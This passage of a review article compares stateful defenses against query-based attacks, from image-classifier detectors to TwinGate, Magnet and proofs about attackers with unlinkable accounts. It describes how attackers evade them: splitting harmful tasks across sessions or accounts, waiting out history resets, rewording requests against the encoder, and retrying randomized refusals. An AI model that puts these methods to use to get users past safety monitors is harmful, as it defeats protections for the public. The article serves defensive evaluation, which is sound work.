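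They then tried other attacks. Their attacker sees the classifier's scores and can send any queries along the way, but the final image must stay close to the original. They measured closeness mainly by the largest change to any pixel. The limit was 5% of the pixel's range, which they later raised to 7% and 9%. They tested QPA and AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, and GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each detector protected a different classifier, so the results for the three aren't directly comparable.

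The group also designed a new attack, DazzlePatch, which disguises its queries to lower the similarity the detector measures between them, then removes the disguise from the final image.

GWAD failed even against the ordinary Square attack, without random cropping. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of images at the 5% pixel limit, according to the group's table (99.4% in their text), and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. A likely reason is that Square was not one of the six attacks on which GWAD's designers trained it. GWAD also failed by its designers' own measure of closeness, which limits the total change to 10% of the size of the image. Only 14.9% of the images met that condition when the attacker used the 5% pixel limit, but 63.7% did at a limit of 1%. Shortening the histogram from 256 values to 16 raised the share of flagged queries to between 36% and 42%, with almost no effect on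 the attacker's success under the pixel limits.

QPA's results also depended on how changes to the image were measured. Square succeeded on 1% of images under a limit on the total change, and on 32.5% under the 5% pixel limit. QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries under the pixel limit. If that run had the usual 700 queries, about 13 got through, close to the 15 that QPA needs before it examines a group. A more aggressive version of Square succeeded on 59.5% of images in one run. After 14 restarts and with the limit raised to 9%, it reached 96%, while DazzlePatch reached 87.5%, so QPA's weakness doesn't depend on the new attack.

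AdvQDet did best. The standard Square attack succeeded against it on 4.5% of images, each time on the first query, before the history held anything to match. The aggressive version of Square succeeded on 14% in one run, and DazzlePatch succeeded on 21%.

### Restarts and history resets

In these tests, a restart means that the attacker begins again with new random choices and an empty query history. This represents an attacker who waits for the service to clear its history. Each new run attacks only the images that survived the earlier runs, and the total includes successes from every run.

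QPA's designers clear its history every 24 hours and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need 333 days. They divided the average attack length, 6,721 queries, by the 20.2 queries that QPA needs on average to detect an attack. Attack lengths vary widely, however. NES on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, takes 49,570 queries, almost a third of the total for all attacks. SurFree on CIFAR-10 takes only 167, and QPA needs about 45 to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days. The 14 restarts in the 2026 test correspond to two weeks of daily resets.

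Wang's group did not specify how often AdvQDet should clear its history. If it were cleared daily, the 21 restarts in the 2026 test would take three weeks. The first run and the restarts together use up to 15,400 queries per image, which would cost about $15 to $23 at commercial prices.

| Runs | Pixel limit | Aggressive Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
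| 1 | 5% | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 34.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | 9% | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

These are the attack success rates against AdvQDet. Restarts helped less and less while the pixel limit stayed the same. DazzlePatch succeeded on 42 of the 200 images in its first run, but on only nine more in runs six to ten combined. Success then jumped each time the group raised the limit, by 14 images in the first run at 7% and by 20 in the first run at 9%. The final 75.5% therefore reflects both repeated runs and more visible distortion. At the 5% limit, which Wang's group had used in their own tests, DazzlePatch never exceeded 39%.

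An attacker may need very few unflagged queries per reset. AdvQDet flagged all but about two of Square's 700 queries in each run (99.7%), but Square still succeeded on almost a quarter of the images after ten runs at the 5% limit. Faster detection could hardly have prevented this, because any detector that compares queries must let at least the first one through.

### Random cropping with a query history

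Ali and colleagues then added a randomized defense to AdvQDet. The defense crops every incoming picture at random and enlarges the crop to full size, so the same picture looks slightly different each time. This is the most direct test so far of combining randomness with a query history.

Cropping reduced DazzlePatch's success rate from 21% to 11% in a single run, and from 75.5% to 49% after 21 restarts at the largest distortion. The paper's summary gives the second reduction as "26.5%", but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 35%. Cropping also removed part of the disguise, so AdvQDet flagged 56% of the queries in the first run instead of 41%.

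With only 200 images, the single-run results are somewhat uncertain. The difference between 21% and 11% is 20 images, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 17 percentage points. For the difference after 21 restarts, the interval is about 17 to 36 points.

The query history and random cropping could plausibly support each other, since the history limits the fresh answers an attacker needs to average out the effect of the crops. However, Ali's group did not test cropping without AdvQDet, so we can't tell from their results how much of the protection comes from the combination. They also didn't report how cropping affects accuracy on ordinary pictures, and a crop can remove the part of a picture that matters.

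An attacker can also use more queries to counter the cropping. When the group raised the limit from 700 queries to 5,000, increased the averaging and adjusted the disguise, the success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%, and the share of queries that AdvQDet flagged fell to 17%. They reported no run with the higher limit and no cropping, so the 17% success rate is not comparable with the 21% in the table. They also didn't run Square against the combined defense. Without cropping, Square succeeded on 49% of images after 21 restarts, the same rate as DazzlePatch with cropping. If cropping does little against Square, an attacker could switch from DazzlePatch to Square and succeed about as often.

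This single study tested only one detector, and its attacker had only begun to adapt to the cropping. The results support adding randomness to a query history to make attacks harder, but an attacker who could wait for 21 resets and accept the largest distortion still succeeded on about half of the images.

### Stored answers and traffic signs

Returning a stored answer does no harm if the two matching pictures show the same thing. If they belong to different classes, the match is worse than an ordinary false alarm because the user receives the answer for the wrong kind of picture. This can happen because an encoder that ignores small alterations may also ignore small differences that matter, such as the number on a speed limit sign. Wang's group did not report AdvQDet's false positive rate, so Ali and colleagues measured how often a picture matched one from a different class.

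| German traffic sign | False positives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40% |
| Pedestrian | 40% | 13.3% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

Wang's group used the stricter threshold of 0.95 for these signs, so the right-hand column is the fairer test. Even at that threshold, nearly three-quarters of the signs for a limit of 80 would have received the stored answer for some other sign. A driver-assistance system could at least detect a refusal, whereas a stored answer gives it a wrong speed limit with no warning.

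False-match rates varied widely between subjects. At a threshold of 0.90, AdvQDet wrongly matched 58% of great white sharks from ImageNet but only 6% of lemons, with 50 pictures of each. In a set of skin images, 97.5% of the pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched pictures from non-cancerous classes. Ali's group thought retraining the prompt tokens on such images might reduce the errors. A stricter threshold would also reduce them, but it involves the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described.

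The stored answer can also be wrong. A randomized classifier might mislabel a picture on the first try and get it right on the next. AdvQDet would keep returning the wrong label to anyone who sent a matching picture until the service cleared the history.

### Output probabilities over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) takes a different approach to harmless pictures that resemble one another. It starts from the observation that an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the classifier's probability for the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. For stills from a security camera, the probability should vary without a trend.

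Their detector works in two phases. The first uses a similarity rule like Blacklight's, but rounds the pixel values more coarsely and adds some randomness to the rounding. It collects similar queries into sequences, and any sequence of at least 15 goes to the second phase. There, the detector takes the label that the classifier gave the first picture and lists the probability of that label for every picture in the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

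Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h.

Here n is the length of the sequence, r_k is the correlation between values k steps apart, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q means the probabilities depend on one another over time. The detector flags the sequence if a Q this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

The group compared the detector with Blacklight on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 queries long, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detector flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight caught every attack too, but it also flagged at least 96% of the camera sequences. When the group adjusted Blacklight's settings to avoid these false alarms, Blacklight caught only about half of the attacks.

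In a second experiment, the group hid attack queries among ordinary pictures and shuffled camera stills. They reported average true positive rates of 100% on both collections, with false positive rates of zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The paper's definitions would make the two rates add up to 100%, so at least one definition is wrong. If 6% is the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged, it is far above the 0.1% that earlier designers aimed for, although the mixture contained unusually many similar pictures.

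Camera stills may still cause false alarms in practice. By design, the 2.5% threshold wrongly flags about one sequence in 40 even when the values are independent. If a camera submits one still a second and the service tests each new batch of 15, it would raise a false alarm about every ten minutes. The probabilities may also drift for harmless reasons, such as fading daylight or a vehicle slowly crossing the picture. None of the 100 camera sequences in either comparison raised an alarm, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

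The evidence that the detector stops adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee's group tested two versions of the 2023 attack on 20 images from each collection, using only the first phase of their detector, and neither version succeeded within 50,000 queries. Both also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The attacks in this test were apparently much less effective than the originals, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence for the detector. The group did not test DazzlePatch or restarts. Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is too late to stop the fastest attacks on small images.

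The second phase would also miss someone averaging out a randomized model's noise. One of the harmless categories consisted of noisy copies of a single picture, and the detector flagged none of those sequences. Lee's group counted this as a success because an attacker might send such copies as decoys. However, someone averaging out the noise would send nearly the same queries, and the answers would vary at random around a fixed value, with no trend for the test to detect.

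## Tracking intent with and without account labels in TwinGate and Magnet

The image detectors link queries that look alike. That doesn't work for decomposition attacks on language models, because the harmless-looking requests in such an attack may share only a purpose. *TwinGate* gives the example of an insurance fraudster who asks separately about overloaded circuits, old wiring and how cables catch fire. An electrician might ask any of these questions.

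TwinGate and Magnet, both published in 2026, look for a common purpose across queries. TwinGate, published in April, ignores accounts and searches the mixed traffic of all users, while Magnet, published in August, keeps a record for each user and assumes that the attacker has only one account. The performance figures below come from the designers' own tests unless another source is named.

### Training an encoder on purpose

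TwinGate passes each request through two text encoders. The first, an ordinary encoder, places requests close together when they mean nearly the same thing. The second is trained to group requests that serve the same harmful goal.

The training and test data began with 8,681 harmful goals from four standard safety test sets. Three language models, modified not to refuse, split each goal into separate requests. The designers kept a split only if the combined answers got the highest harmfulness rating. The same models also split 250,625 harmless tasks, so that the encoder could not recognize attacks by the style of the splitting. Another 603,842 harmless requests, left whole, brought the total to more than 3.62 million requests. Four-fifths went into training, and no goal appeared in both the training and test data.

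Let z_i be the encoder's output for a harmful request i, and let P(i) be the other requests in the training batch that serve the same goal. The training minimizes

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ)].

The outer sum runs over every p in P(i), the inner sum runs over every other request j in the batch, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains request i, one other request with the same goal, and three harmless ones. If all four other requests have a similarity of 0.2 to request i, the fraction in brackets is a quarter and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the similarity of the request with the same goal to 0.8, the fraction rises to 99% and the loss falls below 0.01.

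This is called asymmetric contrastive learning because only harmful requests serve as i. Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes them away from the harmful clusters without pulling them towards one another. A version that clustered all requests in the same way was much worse at detecting attacks.

The training data also included each harmful goal unsplit. Two fragments of a goal may share no words, but each is related to the whole goal, which gives them a common point to move towards during training. The test traffic excluded the unsplit goals because an attacker who splits a task never sends the whole of it.

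### One earlier match is enough

For each new request, TwinGate first looks for the earlier request closest in meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, TwinGate repeats its decision on that earlier request. Otherwise, it looks for the earlier request closest in purpose and blocks the new one if that similarity exceeds a second threshold. It allows everything else and stores each request with its decision.

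Without the first step, the system would refuse the second person to ask for a pancake recipe, because an exact copy of an earlier request also matches its purpose perfectly.

The second step compares the new request with all earlier ones, including those that TwinGate allowed. It has to, because the first fragment of an attack has nothing to match and gets through. The designers also tried requiring two or three matches before a block, in a test with one split per goal:

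| Earlier matches required | Harmful goals detected | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match required, the attacker gets about 1.65 answers before the first block. The middle column counts a goal as detected if TwinGate blocks at least one of the goal's fragments.

Because TwinGate repeats its earlier decisions, a popular question that it wrongly blocks stays blocked for everyone who later asks it in similar words. It also allows copies of any request it has allowed, so someone can send that request 100 times and get 100 fresh answers from the model. TwinGate therefore would not stop plain repetition, which it was not designed to prevent. It could still block variants that keep the same purpose but have changed enough to fail the first comparison.

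### Recall, false positives and speed

On the main test data, TwinGate detected over 76% of the harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%. At the same false positive rate, Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta that judges each request alone, detected far fewer. The test set made this likely, because TwinGate's designers had kept only splits that got past a model's own refusals.

A closer competitor was a sliding-window monitor, which judges requests using a fixed number of earlier ones. It detected a fairly high share of the goals, but its false positive rate exceeded 10%, nearly 100 times TwinGate's at the same recall. The monitor comes from earlier work on single conversations. The test put it at a disadvantage because, without account labels, most requests in the window come from other users.

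A rate of 0.2% would still block 20,000 ordinary requests a day at a service that receives 10 million. The true rate could be higher, for two reasons. Accidental matches become more common as the history grows, and the test portion held only about 360,000 requests, which a service running at TwinGate's top speed would receive in three and a half minutes. The harmless requests also probably included few honest questions about sensitive subjects, because they came from general collections of instructions from which the designers had removed anything a safety filter flagged.

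On four graphics cards, with a million requests in the history, TwinGate handled over 1,700 requests a second and returned 99% of its decisions within 300 milliseconds. The competing filters handled at most about 200 a second on the same hardware because they use language models with seven or eight billion parameters, while TwinGate's encoders have about 400 million. TwinGate can also run while the main model is still processing the prompt, so users might notice no delay.

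One card can store about six million requests. At seven million, the slowest 1% of decisions took over 840 milliseconds. Six million requests is only about an hour of traffic at top speed, so an attacker could wait for earlier fragments to drop out of the history. To make this harder, TwinGate merges similar old entries instead of deleting them. In tests with attack fragments spread as far apart as possible, detection held up well when the history had room for a quarter of all requests, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. Covering a full day at top speed would take about 37 million entries, or seven cards for each encoder. A large provider could afford that, but an attacker could respond by waiting two days between fragments.

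### Attackers who reword their requests

The designers also tested TwinGate against CKA-Agent, an automated attack that splits a goal into smaller requests and tries new ones when earlier ones fail. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time without a defense and 9% with TwinGate. Allowing more attempts did not meaningfully raise its success rate. The designers explain that failed attempts also enter the history and make the next fragments easier to recognize.

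Rewording every fragment raised the success rate to about 16%. When the attacker instead surrounded the fragments with harmless text, the rate was at most 10%. It reached 18% when the attacker had a copy of the encoder and used it to search for wordings far from the requests that TwinGate had blocked. The 18% figure may understate the risk, because the published rule also compares new requests with those that TwinGate allowed, and a better attack would use wordings far from those too.

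*TwinGate* also offers two mathematical arguments that evasion is hard. Requests that avoid matching each other must lie at least an angle r apart, where r depends on the threshold. If all the useful requests for a goal lie within an angle R of that goal in a space of d dimensions, the number that fit is at most

(2R/r)^d.

The designers did not report R or d. If 2R/r were 4, the limit would be 16 requests in two dimensions and about a million in ten, so the formula may rule out very little. In their other argument, they assume that each earlier request excludes a share γ of the possible wordings for the next one. An attacker must then try an average of 1/(1 − γ)^(i−1) wordings for fragment i. If γ is one half, the fifth fragment takes an average of 16 tries, which is not many for a program that can test wordings on its own copy of the encoder.

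In a later test, however, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an adapted version of the public TwinGate blocked nothing at thresholds with acceptable false positive rates (*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*). Two of them had also worked on TwinGate, so the test was not fully independent.

### Spreading a task over sessions

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An assistant usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but the user remembers them. To measure how much this helps an attacker, Isak and Dressman split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into steps with innocent explanations.

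Nine models received the steps in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session with only the outputs it needed from earlier steps. Every combination was run 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs, or 360 per delivery method. A language model graded the combined results of each run against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it earned at least half the points.

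| Delivery | Average success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 18.7% | 15–23% |
| One conversation | 26% | 21–31% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% | 32–42% |

The intervals here are calculated simply from the number of runs, and the first two overlap slightly, although Isak and Dressman report that theirs do not. The difference between one conversation and separate sessions is clearer, at about 11 percentage points. Isak and Dressman suggest that a model recognizes the purpose more easily when it sees all the steps together. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were in separate sessions.

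Results varied widely around the averages from model to model. Across all three delivery methods, GPT-5 mini produced the fake login page in 82% of the phishing runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced it in 3% of runs, but supplied four of the six items on the weapon checklist in more than 70%. Splitting the work over sessions did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The 37.4% therefore depends heavily on which models and tasks the researchers chose.

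The grading was also somewhat generous. The phishing checklist gave one point for a login page without a "demo" label, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned it in 22% of runs although it never made a page. The checklist had a similar point for the phishing email. These two points made it easier to reach the four out of eight needed for a success.

### An inventory for each user

Magnet tries to detect such a project by recording what a user has obtained, whatever reasons the user gave. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which capabilities on the list they provide. The result for session j is a row of ones and zeros, v_j. Magnet combines the rows with a logical OR:

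V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR v_n.

A capability counts as present in V if any session provided it. Magnet flags the user when V contains a chosen fraction of the capabilities for any attack on the list.

Suppose an attack needs four capabilities and the service flags users who have three. A user obtains the first in January, spends a month asking about cooking, then obtains the second in March and the fourth in April. The user's inventory is then 1101, so Magnet flags the user. The cooking questions don't change the inventory, and obtaining the first capability again wouldn't either.

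Magnet doesn't record refused attempts, so it doesn't limit how often someone tries to get an answer from a randomized model. If one attempt succeeds, however, Magnet keeps the capability in its inventory.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios and compared it with two other detectors. One judged every session separately, and the other selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together. The second detector follows the bounded-memory approach that Azarafrooz proposed in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags.

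| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

The paper reports only percentages and omits Magnet's precision, which can be calculated from the other two scores. The counts in the last two columns are inferred by assuming that half of the 336 scenarios were attacks. The counts then match the percentages exactly, and the paper describes the set as balanced.

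Looking across sessions clearly helps, since both detectors that did so found over 60% more attacks than the one that did not. Magnet's own method adds much less. It detected five more attacks than the message-selecting detector and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Magnet wrongly flagged six of 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of 3.6%. In a service with a million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers, it would correctly flag 750 attackers and wrongly flag about 36,000 honest users, so only 2% of the flags would be right. The false-positive rate for honest users may be lower, because some scenarios counted as harmless were apparently failed attacks.

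### Noise and duplicates

Isak and Dressman argue that a detector that selects a few messages from a long history misses important evidence. Their results only partly support this. When they mixed harmless sessions into the attacks, all the detectors continued to perform fairly well, although they claim in the introduction that the message-selecting detector did not.

They then copied the messages of one session many times to crowd out the rest. In a sample of 100 attacks, the message-selecting detector's recall was 59% without copying, 71% with 15 copies and 43% with 25. Magnet's recall was 73%, 62% and 66%. The message-selecting detector's recall dropped sharply at 20 copies, when a single repeated message could fill all 20 places in its memory. Removing duplicates first would probably prevent this. Azarafrooz also used a memory of 50 messages instead of 20. Magnet's recall should not have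 changed, since copies cannot remove anything from the inventory. The variation probably comes from the language model that reads the sessions.

### Merged strangers and split users

As with Blacklight, extra accounts give an attacker no advantage against TwinGate. However, TwinGate may block harmless users who happen to ask about the same subject, because one earlier match is enough to trigger a block and it has no account data to show that two different people asked. For example, if an electrician asks about overloaded circuits and a landlord later asks about old wiring, TwinGate may block the landlord. Someone could also cause such blocks on purpose by asking ordinary questions about a sensitive subject. TwinGate's designers tested a more elaborate form of this sabotage, with text added to mislead the encoder, and the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. They did not report a test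 with plain questions.

Magnet treats the electrician and the landlord as separate users, so neither affects the other. It also gives the service a reason it can check, such as "this user has three of the four parts of a phishing kit". But it detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and it fails if the attacker uses several accounts. For example, if an attack has five parts and Magnet flags anyone with three, an attacker can avoid being flagged by obtaining two parts on each of two accounts and the fifth on another. Verifying three accounts by phone would cost less than a dollar at the American price that the Cambridge researchers reported.

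Isak and Dressman leave such attackers to future work and suggest linking requests by payment method, device or internet address instead. These links can also group strangers' requests together, and an inventory fills up sooner when it covers more people. For example, everyone in a school may share an internet address, and an app may send thousands of customers' requests through one account.

Even a single honest user's inventory can fill up over time, because Magnet never removes anything. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of four capabilities in 0.5% of sessions, independently, and three marked capabilities trigger a flag. The chance of a false flag is 0.3% after 20 sessions and 53% after 200. Some honest users would also accumulate the capabilities without any error by the model, such as a web developer who builds login forms and writes code for sending email. Removing old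 entries would reduce false flags, but it would also help an attacker who works slowly.

TwinGate reads the request and can block it before the model answers. Magnet needs the model's answer, so it adds a capability to the inventory only after the user has received it. The service can compensate by flagging users before their inventory is complete, but this produces more false positives.

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* groups similar activity across all accounts, as TwinGate does, but a match leads only to further review. Each request gets a suspicion score. When the sum of the highest scores in a group exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. The electrician and the landlord could therefore be placed in the same group and still get their answers. In simulated traffic,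 this monitor detected distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

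## Attackers with unlinkable identities and the limits of any history

TwinGate can attribute unrelated users' queries to one attacker, while Magnet can fail to recognize that queries come from the same attacker. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues asked whether any defense based on query history could avoid both errors when the service can see nothing that links the attacker's accounts. They proved limits on what the best possible defense could achieve, then tested ten policies on tasks built to match their assumptions.

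### Who receives the answers

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together. An access coalition is a person or team that can pool all the answers it receives. An attacker with four unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over four linkable groups, while requests from a school's shared account form one linkable group that may include hundreds of coalitions. The service can see only the groups, but the harm depends on which answers each coalition has collected.

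Sun's group considers tasks that the service refuses as a whole and that the attacker's own model cannot complete alone. The attacker can split each task into requests that the service should answer, each of which supplies one or more of the operations the task needs. The attack succeeds when a single coalition has all of these operations.

The defender in the proofs knows far more than any real one. It sees every request so far from every user, has exact group labels, and knows which operations each request would supply. It also has unlimited computing power and can randomize its decisions. It doesn't know future requests or who shares answers with whom. A real defense that uses the same evidence can't do better, because the ideal defender could copy that defense's decisions.

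Memory alone is enough in an easier case, where the defender sees every turn of a single interaction. For this case, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a running record, which they call a watchman, can prevent every attack and still let the model help honest users. Looking at a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't work in general, because the crucial one may be further back. If m fragments matter, the running record may have to distinguish 2ᵐ combinations, but storing one takes only m bits, much like Magnet's inventory.

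The proof assumes that honest users never need an answer that could complete an attack. This assumption fails if the service treats everyone's traffic as a single interaction. For example, a landlord may have a harmless reason to ask about old wiring, but the answer may also be the last one needed by an attacker who has collected the rest through other accounts.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

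Suppose three new accounts ask about overloaded circuits, old wiring and how cables catch fire. In one world, all three belong to an insurance fraudster. In the other, they belong to an electrician, a landlord and a novelist who have never met. The argument that the service cannot tell these worlds apart has four premises:

1. Ordinary people send each of these requests, and the service should answer them.
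2. The three accounts share nothing that the service can detect.
3. Anyone who combines the answers does so outside the service.
4. The defender decides from the traffic alone, plus any random numbers it generates.

The first three premises allow exactly the same traffic in both worlds, down to the wording, timing and account details. The fourth implies that a defender with the same random numbers makes the same decisions in both. If it answers all three requests, the fraudster gets the full set in one world and nobody gets it in the other. If it refuses one, it stops an attack in the first world but turns away an innocent user in the second. Randomizing its decisions doesn't help it tell the worlds apart, because it refuses with the same probability in both.

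Sun's group extends the argument to everything a service can compute from the traffic, including suspicion scores, draft answers and a model retrained on past requests. Identical traffic gives identical results, so a better classifier can identify more precisely what a request provides, but it can't determine where the answer goes.

The three accounts could belong to one attacker or to three strangers, but these possibilities need not be equally likely. If three strangers almost never ask this combination of questions within a day, a defender could refuse the last question and usually be right. The harm from not knowing who controls the accounts therefore depends on how many innocent requests resemble the attacker's and how they are spread over accounts.

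### The frontier for one attempt

To estimate how many innocent requests a defense blocks, Sun's group make a stronger assumption, called role exchangeability. They assume that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for a given operation, whatever the defender has seen. If c innocent users want the same operation, then a defender who blocks the attacker's request with probability P also blocks c × P innocent requests on average.

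Blocking a task's rarest operation stops the task with the fewest innocent refusals. Suppose a task needs operations A and B, and the traffic contains nine innocent requests for A and 49 for B. Refusing every request for A stops the attack but also refuses nine innocent requests. If the service may refuse only 4.5 innocent requests on average, it can flip a coin once to decide whether to refuse all requests for A or none, which stops the attack half the time.

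In general, let D be the number of innocent requests for the rarest operation of each task, added up over all tasks, and let B be the average number of innocent refusals the service will accept. The lowest attack success rate that any policy can guarantee, when the attacker gets one attempt at each operation, is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

The group's dataset has 91 tasks, 365 operation requests and 11,393 matched benign requests, which are innocent requests for the same operations. D is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the matched requests. If the defender can refuse only 1% of them, the formula gives attackers a success rate of 94.3%. The ideal defender does only slightly better than random blocking on this dataset. The tasks need four operations on average, and refusing 1% of requests at random would let all four through about 96% of the time.

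Account labels can change this result. Suppose honest requests for an operation all come from one established customer, such as an engineering firm that needs the same kind of code every week, and the attacker uses new accounts. The defender can then refuse the first request for a chosen operation from any unfamiliar group and allow that group's later requests. In the dataset, this would stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matched requests, or 91 requests, one for each task.

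If every honest request also comes from a new account, novelty can't distinguish the attacker from honest users, and the figure returns to 17.5%. Sun's group also tried 800 random groupings. With 1% of matched requests refused, a rule based on novelty left a median success rate of 80%, and nine-tenths of the groupings fell between about 36% and 91%. The favorable case also depends on the attacker having only new accounts. An attacker who had spent months building up four ordinary-looking accounts, each with its own speciality, would pass as four regular customers.

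### What retries change

Suppose a task needs four requests, and the service blocks each one independently with probability 1%. All four pass with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the attacker can retry each blocked request once, a request fails only when the service blocks it twice, and the chance that all four get through rises to 99.96%. Retrying exploits the randomness of the defense, just as a Best-of-N attack exploits the randomness of the model.

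A defender can avoid this by choosing an operation once and refusing every attempt at it. Retrying then achieves nothing directly, but it makes the policy more expensive. Honest users who meet the same refusals also try again, and every refusal counts towards the service's limit. With up to R attempts per request, the lowest success rate becomes

ASR = max{0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])}.

Here β is the share of matched benign requests that the service refuses, counting retries, and d is the share of matched users the service would have to turn away to stop every attack. The table applies the formula with β = 1%. Sun's group reports the favorable values for two and sixteen attempts, and the other values follow from the group's figures for d.

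| Attempts allowed | Honest users in persistent groups (d = 0.8%) | Honest users in fresh groups (d = 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 98.6% |
| 16 | 92.1% | 99.6% |

For any fixed β below 100%, the success rate approaches 100% as R grows, even against the best randomized policy. This result depends on counting refused requests instead of refused users. If f is the share of honest users who never get an answer, however often they ask, the formula becomes 1 − f/d, which does not depend on the number of attempts. A service that permanently refused 0.8% of honest users could, in theory, still stop every attack in the favorable case. The protection disappears because keeping refused requests at 1% when everyone may try 16 times means permanently refusing only about 0.06% of honest users.

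Refusals also teach the attacker what gets through. The attacker can vary the wording, the age of the account, the timing or the harmless material around a request, and note which versions the service answers. Let r*ᵢ be the chance that the best version of request i passes. With R independent attempts at each request, the whole task succeeds with probability

V = Π [1 − (1 − r*ᵢ)ᴿ],

where the product runs over all the operations the task needs. If the best version of each of four requests passes only half the time, V is about 6% with one attempt, 88% with five and 99.6% with ten. To prevent this, the defender has to block at least one operation in every version, which also shuts out the honest users who need it. The defender learns much less from the same exchange, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent user.

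This second formula assumes that the service is in the same state at each attempt. That isn't true of a defense such as TwinGate, where failed attempts stay in the history and can make later ones easier to recognize. The formula therefore doesn't prove that every stateful defense must fail against a patient learner.

### The test of ten policies

Sun's group began with 500 synthetic programming tasks related to cyberattacks and used nine of them to develop their procedure. Two commercial models refused all of the remaining 491 when given them as whole tasks. When the attacker split them, its own model, a Qwen model with its refusals removed, combined the service's answers into code that passed every test for 262 tasks. The other 229 failed even without a defense, so the success rates below cover only the 262.

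The main dataset contains the 91 tasks with at least ten matched requests for every operation. The group checked each match by running the returned code. They then rotated the attacker's role among the matched requests, so that a policy couldn't succeed by recognizing one writer's style. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests served as unrelated traffic. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

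The table gives results for attackers with one attempt per operation. The group chose each threshold on separate tasks, then applied it to held-out tasks from the main dataset and to 23 tasks of unfamiliar kinds.

| Policy | ASR, held-out tasks | Matched requests blocked | ASR, unfamiliar tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
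| Granite Guardian, a stateless filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of known tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger written by a language model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
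| Perfect ledger for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy stayed within both limits and stopped more than a few percent of the attacks. On the held-out tasks, the four imperfect policies that blocked anything refused the attacker's requests only 1.02 to 1.12 times as often as matched innocent requests. They lowered the success rate mainly by refusing everyone who asked for the same thing.

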